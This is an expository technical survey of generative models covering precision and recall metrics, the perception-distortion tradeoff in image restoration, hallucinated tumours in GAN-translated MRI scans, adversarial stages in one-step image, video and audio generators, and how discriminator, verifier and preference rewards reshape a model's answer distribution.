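FID combines quality and variety in a single number. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed two numbers instead, and *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) developed the version that most researchers now report. Precision is the proportion of generated pictures that fall within the range of the reference data, and recall is the proportion of reference pictures that fall within the range of the generator.

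Nobody knows either range exactly, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate both from 50,000 reference pictures and 50,000 generated ones:

1. Run every picture through a pretrained classifier and keep its features, a long list of numbers that places the picture at a point in space.
2. Around each generated picture, draw a ball that just reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. Together these balls approximate the range of the generator.
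3. Count the proportion of reference pictures that lie inside at least one ball. This is the recall. For precision, draw the balls around the reference pictures and count the generated pictures inside them.

These measures revealed missing variety and poor image quality that FID can fail to detect. BigGAN had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Photographs of lemons don't vary much, so leaving out most of the variation barely changes the FID. Two versions of a face generator had almost the same FID, although one made good pictures with less variety and nearly all of the other's pictures were visibly flawed.

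More recently, Huang and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57). *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that sharp pictures from a few modes can give a low FID, and uses precision and recall as its main targets.

Low recall doesn't always come from the training criterion, because developers can also give up variety on purpose. With truncation, they draw the generator's noise from a narrower range after training, which usually makes the pictures better but more alike. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' tests, full truncation gave high precision and a recall of zero.

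### Do diffusion models cover more of the data?

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from reference pictures, and generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Every kind of reference picture contributes directly to their training loss, as in maximum likelihood, so we would expect them to leave out less than GANs do. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, both from February 2026, compare the recall of GANs and diffusion-type models on ImageNet.

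| Generator | Type | Recall in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* | Recall in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | – | 0.44 |
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.28 | – |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | – | 0.74 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 0.57 | – |
| SiT-XL/2 | diffusion-type | 0.59 | – |
| LDM | diffusion | – | 0.76 |
| ADM | diffusion | – | 0.79 |

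The two columns are not comparable, as StyleGAN-XL's two values show. Within each column, the BigGAN models are far behind, but the newer GANs trail the diffusion models by only 0.02 to 0.06. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on the 64-pixel ImageNet images, with 0.59 for R3GAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Severe mode dropping was therefore a fault of particular GANs, and later ones mostly avoid it, at least on this measure.

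Diffusion models lose variety too. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* also reports the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different items in a collection. The score is 2,534 for the ImageNet pictures, 2,280 for the diffusion model ADM, 2,210 for the GAN StyleGAN-XL and 2,155 for the diffusion model LDM.

A GAN with similar recall can still produce some kinds of picture less often than they appear in the data. A generator that gave answer C once in a thousand times, instead of once in ten, could still have perfect recall. *CADMA* (2026) tested this with data in seven clusters, by gradually moving generated points out of six clusters and into the seventh. The true coverage fell steadily from 1 to 1/7, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' recall differed from it by 0.21 on average. *CADMA*'s own measure pairs each reference point with a nearby generated point and uses each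 generated point only once, so a few points can't count as covering a whole cluster. Its average error was 0.02.

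## Does looking real make an output accurate?

Restoring blurred or noisy photographs is a good test because each result can be compared with a clean original. A discriminator trained on clean photographs scores a restored picture on how closely it resembles clean photographs in general, so the picture can score well without resembling its own original. When a damaged picture could have come from more than one original, perfect realism requires some loss of accuracy.

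### The perception–distortion tradeoff

In the simplest restoration problem, the true value is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the input gives no clue which. Predicting the average, 0, gives an average squared error of 1, the lowest possible. But 0 never occurs in the data, so a discriminator can reject it every time. Choosing −1 or +1 at random with equal chance produces outputs that look exactly like the data, but half of them are off by 2, so the average squared error rises to 2.

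| Output | Average squared error | Earth-mover distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 or +0.5 at random | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 or +1 at random | 2 | 0 |

No method can have a lower error at the same distance from the data, because the error is always 1 plus the average square of the output, and getting closer to the data requires larger outputs. Closing the first half of the distance adds 0.25 to the squared error, and closing the second half adds 0.75.

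Blau and Michaeli (2018), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that image restoration problems in general have a tradeoff curve between realism and accuracy. They measured realism as a divergence between the distribution of restored pictures and that of real ones, which is the kind of quantity a discriminator estimates. They measured error as the average difference between each restored picture and its original. For any measure of difference, and any divergence that is convex in the distribution of outputs, the smallest achievable divergence never rises as the allowed error grows, and the curve is convex. This means that the more realistic the outputs already are, the more error a further gain in realism tends to add. In their experiments, the tradeoff was weaker when they measured the difference using a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels.

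Perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error. A method can achieve this by drawing its output at random from all the originals that could have produced the input, in their true proportions. The true original is itself one such draw. Given the input, the two draws are independent and have the same mean and variance V, so their expected squared difference is 2V. Predicting the mean gives the lowest possible error, V. In the ±1 example, perfect realism requires the full doubling. Engineers usually report squared error as PSNR, a logarithmic score in decibels where higher is better, and doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. If the input fully determines the original, V is zero and realism no longer conflicts with accuracy.

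The theorem only restricts methods that are already on the curve. A poor method can improve in both respects at once.

### Accuracy and realism in a current restoration model

In *PixRestore*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to undo eight kinds of damage, including noise, blur, rain and low light. They also retrained older systems on the same pictures. One of these, PromptIR, learns by regression: it minimises the difference from the clean original, and nothing in that training favours a realistic picture over an average one. The table compares PromptIR with the diffusion model on PSNR and on LPIPS, which measures the difference from the original in a pretrained network's features (lower is better).

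| Task | PSNR, PromptIR | PSNR, PixRestore | LPIPS, PromptIR | LPIPS, PixRestore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | 35.45 | 34.87 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Removing blur | 29.10 | 28.32 | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| Increasing resolution | 27.59 | 27.01 | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| Removing rain streaks | 28.43 | 32.28 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

On the first three tasks, PixRestore has roughly 14 to 20% more squared error than PromptIR, but its pictures are much closer to the originals in the features that LPIPS compares. This looks like the tradeoff between accuracy and realism, although LPIPS is not a pure measure of realism because it also compares each picture with the original. On rain streaks, PixRestore does better on both measures, so PromptIR must be well short of the best possible tradeoff there. A version of PixRestore with about four times as many parameters also beats PromptIR on both measures for blur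 (29.23 and 0.105).

Changing only the number of sampling steps gives a cleaner example. When Sun and colleagues cut a version of their model from ten steps to four and then to one, PSNR rose from 27.66 to 27.75 and 28.07. MUSIQ, a quality score that a network gives to a picture without seeing the original, fell from 54.97 to 54.07 and 53.34. Sun and colleagues suggest that fewer steps accumulate fewer errors. Another explanation, based on the tradeoff, is that a single step from pure noise lands near the average of the possible originals.

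They then trained the model for another 100,000 iterations to work in one step, keeping the squared-error loss and adding a discriminator that takes frozen pretrained features as input. PSNR rose to 28.49 and MUSIQ to 55.52. This is consistent with the theorem, because the earlier model wasn't on the curve. But it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the discriminator, because the model was also trained further for one-step use.

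MUSIQ scores can be badly wrong about restoration. In one example, PixRestore removed rain streaks better than its competitors, but MUSIQ gave its output the worst score and rated the rainy input higher. Sun and colleagues therefore also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that processes text and images, to judge whether the damage was gone.

### Invented and erased tumours

The tradeoff theorem assumes that the generator uses the right proportions of possible originals. A generator trained against a discriminator learns those proportions from the reference data, and they can be wrong for the patient being scanned.

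Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI scan into another and varied the share of scans with tumours in the reference data. When most reference scans were healthy, the translation removed tumours from the images of patients who had them, and when most showed tumours, it added tumours to images of healthy brains. They recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly.

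If the discriminator sees the translated scans but not the input scans, training can push the generator to invent tumours. Suppose 5% of the input scans show a tumour and 50% of the reference scans do. To match the reference distribution, the generator must put a tumour in half its outputs, so at least 45 of every 100 translations contain an invented one. The discriminator would penalise a generator that translated every scan correctly, because only 5% of its outputs would show a tumour.

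One of the methods was CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matched pairs. It trains a generator for each direction, each with its own discriminator. A further loss penalises differences between the original picture and the result of translating it there and back. This seems to force the translation to keep the picture's content, since a tumour removed by the first translation would be hard to restore in the second.

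*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a CycleGAN that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The recovered photographs contained details, such as small dark spots on a roof, that weren't visible in the map. The first generator had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the second had learned to decode it. By altering a map imperceptibly, Chu and colleagues could make the second generator produce a different aerial photograph of their choice. The CycleGAN satisfied its adversarial loss because the map looked real, and its cycle-consistency loss because the second generator restored the photograph. Neither loss required the map to show the roof details visibly.

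A realistic scan also hides how uncertain the result is. If an input leaves a 10% chance of a tumour, the average of the possible scans shows a faint shadow where the tumour might be. A generator that samples from the correct distribution of scans instead shows a sharp tumour 10% of the time and clean tissue the other 90%, so it is wrong 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). A generator that always showed clean tissue would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would miss every tumour.

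### When conditioning or a reconstruction loss helps

One fix is to show the discriminator the input as well as the output. It then compares pairs of an input and its original with pairs of an input and its generated output. If the two sets of pairs have exactly the same distribution, the generator produces the right distribution of outputs for each input.

Suppose the input in the ±1 example reveals the true value. A generator that always outputs the opposite sign still produces −1 and +1 in equal numbers, so a discriminator given only the outputs cannot distinguish them from the originals, although the squared error is 4. A discriminator that is also given the inputs can reject every output, because an input of +1 is never paired with an original of −1. Conditioning the discriminator on the input therefore removes all the error in this case. If the input reveals nothing about the true value,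 the pairs contain no more information than the outputs alone, and the error stays at 2.

With medical scans, a conditioned generator's freedom depends on the scan. It has little freedom with an obvious tumour. But if a scan looks equally typical of a tumour and of healthy tissue, the generator will draw a tumour as often as the training data contained one, which may be ten times too often for patients at a screening clinic. Conditioning also needs matched training pairs, and CycleGAN was appealing because it didn't need them.

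A reconstruction loss, which penalises the difference between the generator's output and the original, also needs pairs. When the input determines the original, this loss selects the accurate output from all the realistic ones and doesn't conflict with the adversarial loss. PixRestore relies on this, because its discriminator never receives the damaged photograph and only the other losses keep the restored picture faithful. When the input fits several possible originals, minimising the sum of the losses produces a compromise. In the original ±1 example, minimising the squared error plus the square of the earth-mover distance gives −0.5 or +0.5, neither of which occurs in the data.

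### Why one-step generators blur

Someone who asks an image generator for "a dog on a beach" has no particular picture in mind, so the output doesn't need to match a particular original. But the average of all suitable pictures would be useless. Realism therefore matters more than squared error for such requests, and current image, video and audio generators use discriminators mainly for this kind of task.

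Diffusion models are trained on squared error, but they avoid the blur by taking many steps, as the ±1 example shows. Suppose the input is (1 − t) × truth + t × noise, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise) and the noise is a standard normal draw. For an input x, the prediction with the lowest squared error is tanh((1 − t)x/t²). With x = 0.3, this is 0.09 at t = 0.8, 0.54 at t = 0.5 and 1.00 at t = 0.2. An early prediction is a blurred average, but the sampler moves only a little way towards it before predicting again with less noise, and it ends at either +1 or −1. A model that has to finish in one step from pure noise predicts 0.

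Distillation makes a model faster by training a student to jump straight to the result that a slower teacher reaches in many steps. The teacher's path is usually deterministic, so each starting noise has one correct endpoint and the student has no competing answers to average. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the student's outputs blur anyway. A likely reason is that the correct endpoint changes too abruptly with the starting noise for a network to learn. In the ±1 example, every negative starting noise should lead to −1 and every positive one to +1. A network whose output changes smoothly gives values in between for noise near zero, and a picture or a song involves enormous numbers of such boundaries.

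Video seems to be especially hard. In *One-Forcing*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how far the path from noise to result in Wan, a video diffusion model, departs from a straight line. They found 92.5% of the departure in the noisiest tenth of the path, where a one-step model makes its only prediction. They then trained four-step students on the same start and end points but moved the intermediate points onto a straight line. After 300 training steps, the students scored 71.1 instead of 61.2 on VBench, a standard test of generated video.

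### How an adversarial stage sharpens the result

Stable Audio 3, which generates music and sound effects from text, is trained in three stages. The first produces an ordinary diffusion-type model that needs 50 or more steps to generate audio. The second uses this model as a teacher for 10,000 steps of distillation with a squared-error loss, which produces a fast but dull student. In the third, Evans and colleagues discard the teacher and train the student against a discriminator on real recordings. Because the student no longer imitates the teacher, it can outperform it.

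The discriminator starts as a copy of the first-stage model with a small scoring network on top. It is relativistic, which means it compares a real recording with a generated one, and both have the same text prompt. Evans and colleagues add the same noise to both recordings before the comparison. Heavy noise leaves only the overall structure to judge, while light noise also leaves the fine detail.

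The finished model still works best with eight steps. In each step, it estimates the clean recording, then adds back a smaller amount of noise for the next step. The table shows the Fréchet Audio Distance, an audio equivalent of FID, for two-minute pieces of music (lower is better).

| Model size | First stage only, 50 steps | All stages, 8 steps | All stages, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.162 | 0.145 | 0.439 |
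| Medium | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.258 |
| Large | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.273 |

With eight steps, the large model takes 0.81 seconds instead of 3.90 and comes closer to real music. With one step, it is far worse than the slow model, so the adversarial stage doesn't fully solve the problem of going from noise to music in a single step. The comparison also doesn't separate the discriminator's effect from the effects of the other changes, because the third stage includes a loss that directly rewards similarity between the recording and the prompt, and Evans and colleagues do not report a version with distillation but no discriminator.

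Feng and colleagues provide such a control for video. Their generator makes a video one compressed frame at a time, taking one step per frame. It learns through distribution matching distillation, which uses a slower teacher and a second, continually retrained network to estimate the gradient of a reverse KL divergence. The one-step videos were blurry even though this method doesn't use squared error against a fixed target. They point to an analysis in which coarse structure dominated the method's updates and fine detail came late. They added a discriminator trained on real videos.

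| Training | VBench total | Visual quality | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching only | 75.3 | 78.3 | 63.2 |
| With the discriminator | 80.4 | 83.2 | 68.9 |

The final configuration of the one-step model scored 83.8, and a 50-step Wan model of the same size scored 84.3. Feng and colleagues note that an earlier 2025 method, Adversarial Post-Training, had already extended adversarial training to one-step text-to-video generation. The successor to Adversarial Post-Training generates one compressed frame per pass through the network, which is fast enough for live streaming.

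The choice of which videos to treat as real also mattered. A competing method trains its discriminator to distinguish a student model's videos from those made by a version of the student that takes one more step. The discriminator's average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.001, compared with 1.53 in Feng and colleagues' own training. When the groups are this similar, the discriminator provides little information about what the student should change.

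### Can a discriminator improve a model that already takes many steps?

In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of what an adversarial loss adds. They took trained diffusion models that generate pixels directly and trained them further with a discriminator, keeping the original loss and the full number of sampling steps. The control had the same starting point, data and amount of training, but no discriminator. The table gives results for the DeCo model. Recall measures variety, DPG measures how faithfully a picture follows a detailed prompt, and TOPIQ is another quality score that doesn't need an original picture for comparison.

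| Extra training of DeCo | FID | Recall | DPG | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss only | 33.27 | 0.361 | 81.6 | 0.711 |
| With a perceptual loss | 34.14 | 0.367 | 81.4 | 0.749 |
| With a discriminator | 28.59 | 0.406 | 83.3 | 0.768 |

The perceptual loss, the usual way to sharpen such a model without a discriminator, rewards similarity to the original in a pretrained network's features. It also added texture, but made the colours duller and the contrast flatter. The discriminator improved all four scores. Recall went up, even though adversarial training has a reputation for reducing variety. This may be because the original diffusion loss still covered every kind of reference picture.

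The discriminator mostly added fine detail. In natural photographs, finer patterns are weaker, following a power law with an exponent of about 2.19 in this reference set. DeCo's pictures had too little fine detail, with an exponent of 2.59, and the discriminator lowered this to 2.24. An ordinary sharpening filter could also match the exponent, but it lowered the FID only to 32.3. The generated pictures were no more similar to their nearest training pictures than before, so the model had not copied the detail from them.

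When a generator makes up the grain of a wooden table, the result is fine if the table is imaginary, because any plausible grain will do. The same grain would be an error in a restored photograph of a particular table.

Real photographs score 0.57 on the quality metric TOPIQ, lower than the outputs of any model in the table, so a higher TOPIQ score does not mean a more realistic picture. Raising the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.01 to 1 increased TOPIQ from 0.769 to 0.804 but worsened CMMD, an alternative to FID, from 0.798 to 0.866, though FID improved slightly. A strong adversarial loss can therefore raise the quality scores of pictures while making them, on some measures, less like the reference data.

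Lin and colleagues left the discriminator out at the highest noise levels. Early in sampling, the model's guess is still an average over many possible layouts, and they argue that demanding realism there puts detail on the wrong shapes. The DPG score was 82.6 when the discriminator was used at all noise levels and 83.4 with the best starting point. It fell to 82.3 when the discriminator started very late, because there was little left to improve.

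The same procedure did not work on two latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a separate, frozen decoder turns into pixels. Some scores improved and others got worse, and the proportion of fine detail hardly changed. Sending the decoded pictures to the discriminator gave even worse results, with recall for one model falling from 0.433 to 0.188. Lin and colleagues found that the decoder weakened changes in fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11, so the generator had little control over the flaws the discriminator penalised. This probably explains part of the failure, but the models also differ in other ways. Stable Audio 3 avoids the problem by running its discriminator on the compressed codes.

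Compression also limits accuracy in restoration, because no loss on the generator can recover detail that the encoder has discarded. When Sun and colleagues trained the same small architecture on pixels and on three kinds of compressed code, the pixel version reached a PSNR of 26.6. The best compressed version reached 22.8, which means its squared error was more than twice as large.

### Training with the adversarial loss alone

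Most fast image generators combine a discriminator with other losses. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, set out to show that a single adversarial loss is enough. They took only the starting parameters from SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, and trained the new model to make a picture in one step, using a discriminator on 500,000 real images. It had an FID of 11.0, compared with 19.3 for SDXL. Starting from a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they got 13.7, compared with 18.0 for the original model using 40 steps.

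The discriminator receives picture features from a frozen pretrained network, randomly mixed so that it can't rely on a few prominent ones. With a single fixed mixture, FID fell to 14.5, then began to rise. By then the discriminator scored real pictures about 5 points higher than generated ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixture with a new random one, the gap dropped to about zero. The discriminator had learned to separate real from generated pictures only under the original mixture, so training put little pressure on the generator to correct faults that were hard to detect through that mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID to 12.1, and a stricter slope penalty lowered it to 11.0. Randomly altering the discriminator's input pictures, a standard remedy for overfitting, barely helped.

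Li and colleagues selected the saved version with the lowest FID, which biases the reported FID in its favour. The one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced pictures that were closer to real photographs overall, but it did slightly worse than the original on other measures. It scored 0.66 instead of 0.69 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects that the prompt asked for. It also scored lower on three models of human preference.

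### Making the discriminator read the prompt

A text-to-image model's output is accurate if it follows the prompt. A discriminator given only the image can't penalise a realistic cat for not being the dog the user asked for. As in restoration, the solution is to give the discriminator the input as well, which here is the prompt.

How the discriminator receives the prompt affects how well the generated picture matches it. Li and colleagues measured this match with CLIP, a pretrained model that compares pictures with text. The generator scored 0.320 when the discriminator did not receive the prompt and 0.322 when it received a one-vector summary. Letting the discriminator relate each part of the picture to individual words raised the score to 0.331, the same as SDXL's.

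A discriminator may also ignore the prompt if it can identify generated examples more easily by their poor sound or texture. Evans and colleagues therefore train theirs on a second task, distinguishing real recordings with their own prompts from real recordings with mismatched prompts. Sound quality doesn't help with this task, so the discriminator has to learn how the prompts relate to the audio.

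Lin and colleagues tested the discriminator with and without the prompt, starting it at the same point in sampling both times. Adding the prompt improved realism (FID fell from 31.2 to 28.6) and slightly improved accuracy (DPG rose from 82.9 to 83.3), but it reduced variety (recall fell from 0.450 to 0.406).

### Sharp one-step generators without a discriminator

One-step outputs can also be made sharp without a discriminator. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose Priming Models, which learn in two stages. In the first, the network learns to reconstruct pictures from a mixture of 20% picture and 80% noise, using squared error and a perceptual loss. Its one-step samples are still poor after this stage. In the second, the network generates batches of pictures from pure noise, and a fixed pretrained network computes their features. An optimal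 transport loss, closely related to the earth-mover distance, pulls these features towards those of real pictures, while a second term pushes the generated pictures apart so that they don't all move to the average.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the larger model reached an FID of 1.19 in one step. The best version of Drifting, an earlier method that also matches distributions directly, reached 1.61 with about six times the training compute. The main comparisons are with diffusion-type and other distribution-matching generators, so they don't show whether a GAN with the same architecture would do better.

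The first stage was essential, and one of Park and colleagues' tests connects this to the ±1 example. They varied the amount of noise in the first stage and kept the second stage the same. A smaller model reached an FID of 1.65 with 80% noise, but a much worse 65 with 100% noise. Pure noise contains no information about the picture, so the network can learn only the average picture for each class from reconstruction, which is a poor starting point for the second stage.

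Park and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next frame of video from a robot's camera, given the robot's actions. The true next frame is known, so both accuracy and realism can be measured. FVD is a version of FID for video that also accounts for motion.

| Robot videos | Model | PSNR | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Diffusion-type, 32 steps | 25.4 | 7.8 | 27.2 |
| RT-1 | Priming, 1 step | 26.8 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
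| Bridge-V2 | Diffusion-type, 32 steps | 23.4 | 11.0 | 39.9 |
| Bridge-V2 | Priming, 1 step | 24.5 | 2.8 | 32.6 |

The one-step model was more accurate than the 32-step model on both datasets and had more realistic frames, as measured by FID, though its motion was less realistic on RT-1. Some gain in accuracy would be expected from a model that predicts something close to the average of the possible next frames, because a many-step sampler picks one of them at random and can have up to twice the squared error as a result. Averaging can't explain the better FID, so the 32-step model was probably well short of the best possible trade-off between accuracy and realism.

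*Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with networks that predict, for each prompt, the mean and covariance of the features of real pictures and of generated ones. The generator learns to reduce the differences. Like a discriminator, these networks must keep training as the generator changes, but they learn by regression, not by classifying pictures as real or generated. With this method, a one-step version of the text-to-image model FLUX.2 klein scored 0.846 on GenEval, compared with 0.794 for the slower model it started from.

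Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still be very different. In the ±1 example, the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the standard bell curve, but almost none of the bell curve's values are exactly −1 or +1. A discriminator could easily tell the two apart. Matching the mean and covariance is enough only if the features are well chosen. For example, if the feature is the absolute value, the data have mean 1 and variance 0, and any generator that matches those two numbers can produce only −1 and +1. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for images, where the first two moments identify the data only in spaces whose features carry a lot of meaning, and not in raw pixels.

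## How do discriminator, verifier and preference rewards differ in what they select?

Developers can train the same model with rewards from a discriminator, a verifier or a preference model with few code changes, but the choice of reward determines which answers become more common. Applying each reward to the three-answer question from the same starting point shows how much the results can differ.

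### Three objectives

With a perfect discriminator, training the generator minimises a divergence between its outputs and the reference data. This divergence is smallest when the generator produces each output as often as it appears in the reference data.

With a verifier, the goal is a high pass rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the objective as the average over problems of

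ρ = Σ π(y) r(y)

where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. ρ is therefore the probability that the policy solves the problem in one attempt.

With a preference model, the goal is a high predicted rating from people. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

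P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ is again the squeezing function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. The preference model learns its scores by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons, which Zhao describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does a comparison of scores between two prompts.

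Chi and colleagues' discriminator uses the same loss, but the teacher's answer always counts as the chosen one, so an answer's ideal score falls as the student gives it more often. A person's choice between two answers doesn't depend on how often the model writes either, so an answer's preference score stays the same as the model changes.

### The best policy under a fixed reward

With the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref, the policy maximises

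J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As with a frozen discriminator, the solution is p\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence between π and p\* and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π equals p\*, so p\* is the unique best policy. Training with a verifier or a preference model therefore also matches the model to a target distribution. That target is the starting model's distribution reweighted by the reward, whereas in adversarial training it is the distribution of the reference data.

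Suppose the starting policy already matches the reference shares in the three-answer example, and β is 0.5. The verifier gives 1 to the correct answers B and C and 0 to the wrong answer A. The preference model gives A a score of 1, B 0.5 and C 1.5. These made-up scores represent a case where people find the wrong answer A more pleasing than B, the plain correct one.

| Answer | Start | Discriminator | Verifier | Preference model |
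|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| B (correct) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| C (correct, better explained) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The best discriminator returns 0.5 for every answer, so their shares don't change. The verifier multiplies the weights of B and C by the same factor, e² or about 7.4, so B remains four times as common as C. The preference model triples C's share but also slightly increases A's. The share of correct answers falls from 50% to 46%, even though the average preference score rises from 0.85 to 1.07.

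A's share rises at first because its score of 1 is above the starting average of 0.85. As β gets smaller, C becomes more common and raises the average, and once the average passes 1, A's share falls. It peaks at 56% when β is 0.72 and drops to 3% when β is 0.1, where C has 97%. Weakening the penalty helps here only because the best answer, C, also has the highest score. If A had the highest score, A would end up with nearly all the share instead.

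Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, compared similar rewards on a real task, judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. Their 7-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 35.0%. Training on the correctness of the final judgement raised this to 57.7%. Training on a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps and generally learns from human preference data, raised it to 54.7%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, and using the process score only to order answers within each group, raised it to 59.5%. In the three-answer question, this combined method would rank C first, B second and A last. An earlier model, trained with automatic checks on its reasoning steps, did slightly better, at 60.8%.

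The process score did much better here than in the invented example above, presumably because sound reasoning usually leads to a correct answer. But on general medical questions, training on the process score without a correctness check produced outputs that were inconclusive or that the team couldn't parse.

### When the reward stops changing the policy

A discriminator gives no useful signal once the generator matches the reference data, however good or bad those data are. A verifier gives none when all the answers to a problem pass, or when none do. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show this by writing the policy gradient as

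ρ(1 − ρ) × (average direction that favours passing answers − average direction that favours failing ones)

The factor in front, ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the pass rate, is 0.25 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 0.0099 for one that it solves 1% of the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), or 0.5 and 0.0995 for the same two problems, so hard problems lose less of their influence. But at a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no passing answer, and those groups contribute nothing.

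Training against a preference model has no such natural end point. Some answer almost always scores higher than the others, even when all are good, so the policy keeps changing until the penalty balances the reward or somebody stops the run.

### Variety among the answers that pass

In the example, B and C kept their original ratio under the verifier reward only because of the penalty. Dymetman points out that without it, every policy that always passes gets the same reward, whether it gives B every time, C every time or any mixture.

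*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this push. A small calculation shows how this can happen on a flat objective. Suppose the policy stores one number for each answer and gives the answer a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. An exact gradient step changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. B starts out four times as probable as C, so its number grows four times as fast at first. With small steps, B is about 30 times as probable as C by the time 99% of the answers are correct.

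In theory, a KL penalty prevents this. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with all its failing answers removed. Here that means 80% B and 20% C. But a real network can't represent every distribution, and he argues that it may therefore still collapse onto a few passing answers. In his toy example, three of the five possible outputs pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. For small enough β, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective.

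### Can a reward take a model beyond its examples?

A generator that fully meets the discriminator's criterion is exactly as accurate as the reference data. In the example, its accuracy would stay at 50% however long training continued. Real adversarial training can end up above or below that level, but the criterion does not reward exceeding it.

A verifier needs no example answers, so the quality of examples doesn't limit how good the policy can become. The policy still has to produce a passing answer before the reward can reinforce it. Researchers disagree about how far training with a verifier takes a model beyond what it could already do.

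In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after training with a verifier. To find the source of the improvement, they let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens, but it recovered 90.5% of the improvement and nearly doubled the length of the answers. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The untrained model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning if something else made a few of the decisions.

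The trained model's outputs were also less varied. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, estimated which problems were within a model's reach by checking whether it solved them at least once in 256 attempts. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, ordinary RLVR lowered the share solved by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds in which the model first learned from a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then trained with the verifier, which raised the share by 9.8 points. Examples therefore helped the models solve problems that the verifier's reward alone had left out of reach. These were short runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters,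 and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend a model's reach.

A preference model is also not limited by examples, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In the table above, the preference model raised C from 10% to 30%, whereas a discriminator trained on the same answers would never raise it above 10%. Here too, the policy must first produce the better answer, and people must notice that it is better.

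### What each reward needs and what it leaves open

| | Discriminator | Verifier | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data required | Examples, with no judgement of their quality | Problems with known answers, tests or a proof checker | Human choices between pairs of answers |
| Does an answer's score change during training? | Yes, as the generator changes | No | No, unless developers retrain the model |
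| What the reward leaves open | Whether a common kind of answer is true or useful | Style, clarity, variety and usually the reasoning | Errors that people don't notice |
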